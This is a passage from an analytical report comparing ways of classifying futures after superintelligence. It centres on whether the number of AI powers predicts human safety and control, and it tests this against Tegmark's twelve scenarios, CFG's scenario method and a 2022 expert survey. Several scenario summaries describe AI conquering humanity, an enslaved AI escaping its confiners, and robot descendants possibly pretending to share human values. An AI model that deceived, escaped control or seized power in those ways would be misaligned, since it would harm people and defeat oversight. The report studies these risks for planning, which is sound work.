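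Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a faster response in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to achieve dominance, and call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If every state expects such a response, none has much to gain from racing for dominance.

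Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognize a nuclear attack, but a bid for AI dominance might look like ordinary commercial research until very late. Two governments could easily disagree about when it began. A state might also hide its data centres or spread them out. The threat is most useful while projects need huge, visible buildings, and it would no longer deter the leader if a breakthrough let it pull ahead using chips it already had. War could also start by mistake, because a government that wrongly thinks its rival is about to win has a reason to strike first.

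Standoffs of this kind are easier to manage with few powers. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concludes that humanity could probably survive several superintelligences if a handful of governments controlled them, but not if there were many. If each power has a 1% chance each year of starting a catastrophic war, the yearly risk is about 5% with five powers and 63% with a hundred. The added risk gives the top powers a reason to stop others from joining them, so the number of powers could shrink without falling to one.

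A world of several powers is most likely to last if defence has the advantage over attack. If each power can protect its data centres, leaders and population at a modest cost, it doesn't need to form alliances in time or guess correctly what its rivals are planning. Leads and growth rates would then matter much less, because a power with 5% of the world's output could still be impossible to conquer.

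### Would a single power last?

We have been assuming that a single power, once established, would last forever. Past empires broke up when rulers died, heirs quarrelled or soldiers changed sides. AI could remove some of these causes. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go* compares an institution run by AGI to a Supreme Court that could ask Madison and Hamilton what they had meant by the American Constitution. The essay also says that even deeply entrenched values have always changed in the end, because people die and new generations replace them. Rulers who did not age, or AIs that served a ruler's goals forever, would remove this source of change.

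Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in 2022 that AGI would make such lock-in technically possible by letting an institution preserve a detailed set of goals without error and pursue them for millions of years, perhaps trillions. Computers can keep many copies of data and correct any copy that changes, so the goals need not drift as they do when people pass them on. The institution would also need enough power to put down rebellions and survive natural disasters, and a civilization from another star might still overthrow it.

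This is an argument about what is possible. A dictator who tried to lock in a set of goals might describe them badly, and an AI that followed the description exactly would preserve the mistake. A more thoughtful ruler might leave room for later changes. A singleton that spread to other stars would also have to trust its colonies, because an order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest one. Bostrom notes that a world government on Earth would not count as a singleton if independent colonies were within reach.

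If a single power can break up, how often the world has one depends on how likely a breakup is compared with several powers becoming one. Suppose that in any year there is a 1% chance that several powers become one, and a 0.1% chance that a single power breaks up. In the long run, the world would have one power about 91% of the time. If both chances were 1%, it would have one power half of the time, and neither arrangement would be permanent.

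Lock-in doesn't require a single ruler either. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that most of the world's economic and military powers set up together. Five powers could instruct such an institution to preserve all five, with fixed borders and shares of space, for as long as it ran. This world of several powers would last, although Bostrom might call the institution a singleton.

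### Counting powers when the lasting decisions are made

If several powers nearly always give way to one, an axis based on the final number of powers would put almost every future in the same group. The important differences would then be within that group, between a world republic and a dictatorship, or between an AI that cares about people and one that doesn't. A scheme for the very long run would do better to start with those differences.

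But a world of several powers might last for decades, and some decisions made in that time could be permanent. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* lists events that could have very lasting effects and are fairly likely within our lifetimes, including the creation of institutions enforced by AGI and the widespread settlement of space. A single power could decide how these happen without consulting anybody, while each of five powers could hold out for terms it likes.

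| Invented history | Powers when the lasting rules are made | Powers two centuries later |
|---|---|---|
| One state seizes control and keeps it | One | One |
| Five states write a constitution and then merge | Five | One |
| Five states divide space between them and stay separate | Five | Five |
| One state makes the rules and then breaks up | One | Five |

Classifying the histories only by the last column would group the first two together, even though the single power in the second inherits a constitution that five parties had to agree on. That power may protect religions, languages and ways of life that the lone conqueror in the first would have ignored. Conversely, the five powers in the fourth history live under rules that only one party chose.

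The number of powers at the time of the bargain is still an incomplete guide. It is the number of parties that could refuse a deal, but it also matters whom they represent and how much they would lose by refusing. Five dictators could agree on a constitution that served only themselves, while a single democracy could consult billions of people. The strongest dictator might also get nearly everything he wanted by threatening the other four.

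How much a temporary arrangement matters therefore depends on how far ahead the planner looks. For a defence ministry with a thirty-year plan, a fifty-year standoff is effectively permanent. Someone who cares about the next million years has reason to ask how many powers there will be when the lasting rules are made, rather than how many there will be at the end. But people may not recognize that moment until it has passed. States that sign a treaty on AI inspections, for example, might see it as a routine safety measure, and only later generations would learn that it had set the lasting rules.

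## Comparing the axes on one set of scenarios

To compare the four candidate axes fairly, we need to apply them all to the same scenarios. The best-known set is in *Life 3.0* (2017), where the physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve worlds that could follow the race to build AGI. Researchers still use his list. For example, *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) uses it to summarize the possible fates of humanity.

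Tegmark introduces the worlds with seven questions, including whether the reader wants superintelligence to exist, whether humans should survive, and whether humans or machines should be in control. None is about the number of powers. Tegmark's *Superintelligence survey* (2017), whose published results cover 14,866 people, also includes a question about who should be in control but none about how many powers there should be. His list of worlds is therefore not quite neutral, since he was thinking about control from the start.

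### Twelve worlds

In four of the worlds, humans live with superintelligent AI that they do not control. In Libertarian Utopia, many such AIs own most of the zones where only machines live. They respect human property elsewhere, and many landowners have sold them a little land for a guaranteed income. The Benevolent Dictator is a single AI that runs everything to make people happy. It lets people choose among sectors devoted to art, religion, parties or wildlife, but makes them all wear a bracelet that can sedate or execute them. The Protector God also aims to make people happy, but it hides so well that many doubt it exists. The Zookeeper keeps some humans much as we keep pandas in zoos.

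Superintelligence has a narrower role in two other worlds. The Gatekeeper stops anyone from building a second superintelligence and otherwise leaves people alone, even if they are about to wipe themselves out. The Enslaved God works for the humans who confine it, who might use it to end poverty or to have themselves treated as gods.

Humans survive without superintelligence in three worlds. In Egalitarian Utopia, robots make nearly everything for free, and everyone gets an income. In the 1984 scenario, a global surveillance state bans the relevant research. In Reversion, a small group uses its AI to kill most of humanity with a plague, erase modern technology and return the survivors to medieval farming. The AI then destroys itself.

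Humans die out in the last three scenarios. AI kills them in Conquerors. In Descendants, they die out gradually and contentedly after raising robot children. In Self-Destruction, they kill themselves, for example in a nuclear war, before they can build superintelligence.

### Classifying the worlds

The next table reduces each axis to two answers, because an axis with more categories would seem to predict better just by dividing the scenarios into smaller groups. "People's values" means that the values of people in general direct what happens. The third axis covers only how widely people share the gains, because who is in command is nearly the same as one of the outcomes. "Influence" means that people in general can steer their society.

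The last two columns are the outcomes we want to predict. Humans are safe if most are protected from violent death and humanity is not dying out. Humans are in control if some of them, however few, make the most important decisions. For Self-Destruction, we count the powers that existed just before the end.

The codes are this report's own, not Tegmark's. A question mark means that another reader could reasonably disagree with the code.

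| World | Powers | People's values | Gains shared | Influence | Safe | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Several | No | No | No | No | No |
| Benevolent Dictator | One | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Several? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes? | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | One? | Yes? | Yes? | Yes? | No? | Yes? |
| Protector God | One | Yes | No? | No? | Yes | No? |
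| Enslaved God | One | No? | No? | No? | No? | Yes |
| Conquerors | One? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Descendants | One? | Yes? | Yes? | No | No | No |
| Zookeeper | One | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| 1984 | One | No | No? | No | Yes? | Yes? |
| Reversion | Several? | No? | No? | Yes? | No | Yes |
| Self-Destruction | Several | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the 48 codes on the four axes, 19 are doubtful. Tegmark writes that "one or more AIs" might conquer us, and he mentions a government in Egalitarian Utopia without saying whether it is the only one. The robot children in Descendants adopt human values, but they could be pretending. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a short guide to the book, adds that helper robots abound in Gatekeeper, which suggests widely shared gains but leaves open who owns them.

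### How much each axis tells us

Information gain is the drop in uncertainty about an outcome once we know where a world falls on an axis. If a share p of the worlds have some outcome, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

It is 1 bit if half of the worlds have the outcome, as with a coin toss, and 0 if all or none do.

Humans are safe in five of the twelve worlds, so the uncertainty about whether they are safe is 0.98 bits. They are safe in four of the eight worlds with one power (1 bit) and in one of the four worlds with several (0.81 bits). The weighted average is (8 × 1 + 4 × 0.81) / 12 = 0.94 bits, so knowing the number of powers reduces the uncertainty by about 0.04 bits. In the fishing town, learning who owned the boats reduced the uncertainty by 0.19 bits.

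We did the same calculation for every axis and got the following gains. The brackets show the lowest and highest values we can get by changing an axis's doubtful codes while keeping the outcomes fixed.

| Axis | Gain about safety | Gain about control |
|---|---|---|
| Number of powers | 0.04 (0.01–0.65) | 0.01 (0.00–0.34) |
| Whose values prevail | 0.07 (0.00–0.41) | 0.00 (0.00–0.20) |
| Sharing of gains | 0.01 (0.00–0.62) | 0.01 (0.00–0.65) |
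| Human influence | 0.01 (0.00–0.25) | 0.41 (0.00–0.62) |

Most of these gains are negligible. A label put on four of the twelve worlds at random would gain about 0.07 bits on average. Only human influence does clearly better, and only for control.

How the doubtful scenarios are coded affects the gain more than the choice of axis does. Suppose a reader codes Egalitarian Utopia as having a single world government, and Gatekeeper, Conquerors and Descendants as having several powers. Humans are then safe in five of the six worlds with one power and in none of the six with several. The gain rises to 0.65 bits, and this reader might conclude that we should want a singleton. A reader who changes only Reversion, on the grounds that one group imposed it, gets a gain of 0.01 bits.

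Tegmark chose the twelve invented worlds to cover the range of ideas that people discuss, so even perfect codes would not make them a sample of likely futures. The calculation gives plausible and absurd worlds the same weight.

The list also contains few of the worlds that the number of powers is meant to sort. Only Libertarian Utopia clearly has several superintelligent powers. Tegmark considers a world where rival groups of humans each have an enslaved superintelligence, but sets it aside as probably unstable, because whichever side thought it had the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, and the weaker side might take risks that let its own AI escape. Many planners now worry about similar worlds, such as RAND's Cold War 2. If the list had ten versions of this world, the number of powers might look more useful, or the ten might turn out to have little in common.

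### When an axis restates the outcome

Defenders of the number of powers as the main axis have a good reply to the one high score in the table. If people in general can steer their society, then some humans are in control, so all three worlds with human influence had to count as human-controlled. Predicting human control from human influence in those worlds is therefore trivial.

The values axis's score for safety can rise in a similar way, from 0.07 to 0.41 bits, if we decide that people's values do not prevail in Gatekeeper and Descendants. The obvious reason to do so is that the AIs in those worlds are willing to let humanity die out. But then "people's values prevail" partly means that nobody powerful is willing to let people die out, which is close to saying that people are safe.

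Some maps of the future openly use outcomes as axes. Globaia's *How It Could Go* places 26 futures by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results. Such a map can help a reader decide which futures to hope for, but not predict control or wellbeing, because both must be judged before a future can be placed on it.

On this defence, the number of powers comes earlier in the chain of causes. Whether a patient is in hospital next year would be a very good indicator of their health then, but blood pressure is more useful because a doctor can measure and treat it today. Similarly, a government can roughly count the countries and companies near the front of AI development, and can change that number with chip controls or by merging projects, but it can't order good values to prevail.

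This is the best argument for putting the number of powers first, and it counts against vague axes such as "good values". But a variable that is easy to measure early is useful only if it changes the odds. On Tegmark's list, the number of powers barely changes them unless we resolve the doubtful cases in its favour.

The rival axes also have early versions that we can check now, such as who controls access to a model's weights, how many households own shares in AI companies, and whether a data centre closes when its city votes to close it. Laws can change all of these, and none of them is just another way of saying whether people will be safe in 2100. It would be fairer to compare the number of powers with facts like these than with whether good values win in the end.

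The number of powers may itself depend partly on people's values. Tegmark imagines a parallel Earth where everyone shares one language, culture, set of values and level of prosperity, under a world government whose member nations have police but no armies. He thinks present technology would probably be enough to keep that world stable. If he is right, our own world has several powers partly because its people want different things.

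Competition between companies can also come first. In Tegmark's opening story, a company secretly uses its AI to do online piecework, doubles its money daily and eventually takes over the world. If its competitors had similar software, the price of the work would fall to almost nothing and the company could not pay for the takeover.

### Starting without a main axis

Planners can avoid choosing a main axis at the start. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) turned each of its nine remaining variables into a yes-or-no question, which gave 2⁹ = 512 combinations. Four of the questions are about the technology and its safety:

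- whether AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps
- whether they can make AI research at least three times faster
- whether safeguards prevent large-scale misuse
- whether anyone can keep AI aligned once humans can no longer check its work

The other five are about who has the technology and how they treat each other:

- whether one developer is at least a year ahead
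- whether the American lead over China is less than a year
- whether powerful models are free to download
- whether both governments have launched huge projects to beat each other
- whether a binding treaty limits development

CFG kept variables that could change major decisions and were as independent of each other as possible. It dropped job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes. None of the nine questions is about who shares the gains or whether people keep their influence, and only the one on alignment comes close to values. CFG removed variables late in the causal chain, and with them much of what the rival axes measure, before anybody could compare those axes with the number of powers.

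CFG's researchers then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. They ruled out a national arms race without automated AI research, because without that automation governments would probably not treat AI as a security emergency. They also ruled out a developer with a year's lead combined with a narrow American lead and no treaty. This assumes the leading developer is American, but a Chinese company could be a year ahead of everyone. They said they left out powerful open models that cause no large-scale harm because harmful cases matter more to policymakers, not because harmless ones are unlikely.

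CFG lists four such rules. If each removes every combination that fits it, 210 of the 512 remain. The researchers narrowed the rest to about ten by grouping similar combinations and asking which worlds a policymaker most needed to see. Competition between the United States and China was one of their priorities. So they still had to decide what matters most, through a series of judgements at the end rather than by choosing a main axis at the start.

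Twenty outside experts then commented on the drafts. In the first draft of the arms-race scenario, rivalry ended in acute conflict, but some experts thought the two sides might settle into a long standoff, so CFG wrote both endings. After Chinese developers released strong open models, CFG also gave its fast-takeoff scenario another ending, in which development is spread across more countries. CFG ended up with five scenarios with two endings each, and gave none of them a probability.

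To present the five scenarios, CFG arranged them by the speed of progress and the concentration of development. A busy official can remember this arrangement, and it still shows how much time there is to act and how many developers a government has to deal with, both of which matter to almost any policy.

But the display doesn't show whether alignment works, whether there is a treaty, or how life goes for most people. The Plateau scenario, where progress is gradual and several actors compete, has two very different endings. In one, investors lose interest in AI, but cheap open models help doctors and programmers, and people have time to adapt. In the other, a group strips the safeguards from a powerful open model, and criminals use it to attack shops, delivery networks and town governments. An official who planned only for "gradual and decentralized" would not know whether to encourage open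 models or restrict them.

The numbers CFG attached to its scenarios have a similar gap. CFG estimated the largest amount of computing used to train a model and how far AI has automated AI research. Both are useful for tracking how fast AI advances, but readers have to look in the stories to learn what happens to wages or elections.

CFG's method is still better than starting with two axes, because a reader who dislikes the display can go back to the nine variables and arrange the scenarios differently. This becomes difficult with more variables. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses 14 variables with three or four values each, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. That is too many to read through, so the paper uses an algorithm to sort pairs of values into clusters, and the user chooses the number of clusters.

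### What experts thought mattered

Kilian and colleagues also asked AI researchers, risk analysts and others to rate each value of the 14 variables for its likelihood and for its impact on security and stability. They received 79 sets of ratings for likelihood and 42 for impact. If a variable matters, the impact ratings of its values should be far apart. The next table shows this gap for five variables, with ratings out of 100.

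| Variable | Lowest impact | Highest impact | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| How developers compete | Cooperation, 13 | Arms race, 86 | 73 |
| Speed of takeoff | Slow, 20 | Fast, 88 | 68 |
| Who develops advanced AI | A coalition, 15 | An institution, 77 | 62 |
| Time until it arrives | Over 40 years, 34 | Under 20 years, 78 | 44 |
| How widely it spreads | Decentralized, 40 | Centralized, 75 | 35 |

The last variable is the closest to the number of powers. Its middle value, multipolar, has an impact of 56. The variable's gap of 35 points is the twelfth largest of the 14, while the two governance variables have gaps of 58 and 67 points.

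The experts surveyed thought a multipolar spread of AI more likely (66) than a centralized one (38). If they are right, a scheme that first separates one power from several would put most of the likely futures in the same group. That group would include both an arms race and international cooperation, which the experts rated further apart than the extremes of any other variable.

These ratings are weak evidence, because the survey is from 2022 and AI has changed a lot since. Some respondents had only basic knowledge of the subject, and many found impact hard to judge. Respondents also rated each value separately, so the survey can't show whether an arms race is worse between two powers than among five. An arms race needs at least two competitors, so the ratings for competition may reflect some of the importance of the number of powers. The survey had no variable for how people share the gains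 or whether they keep their influence, so it can't show how experts would have ranked those axes.
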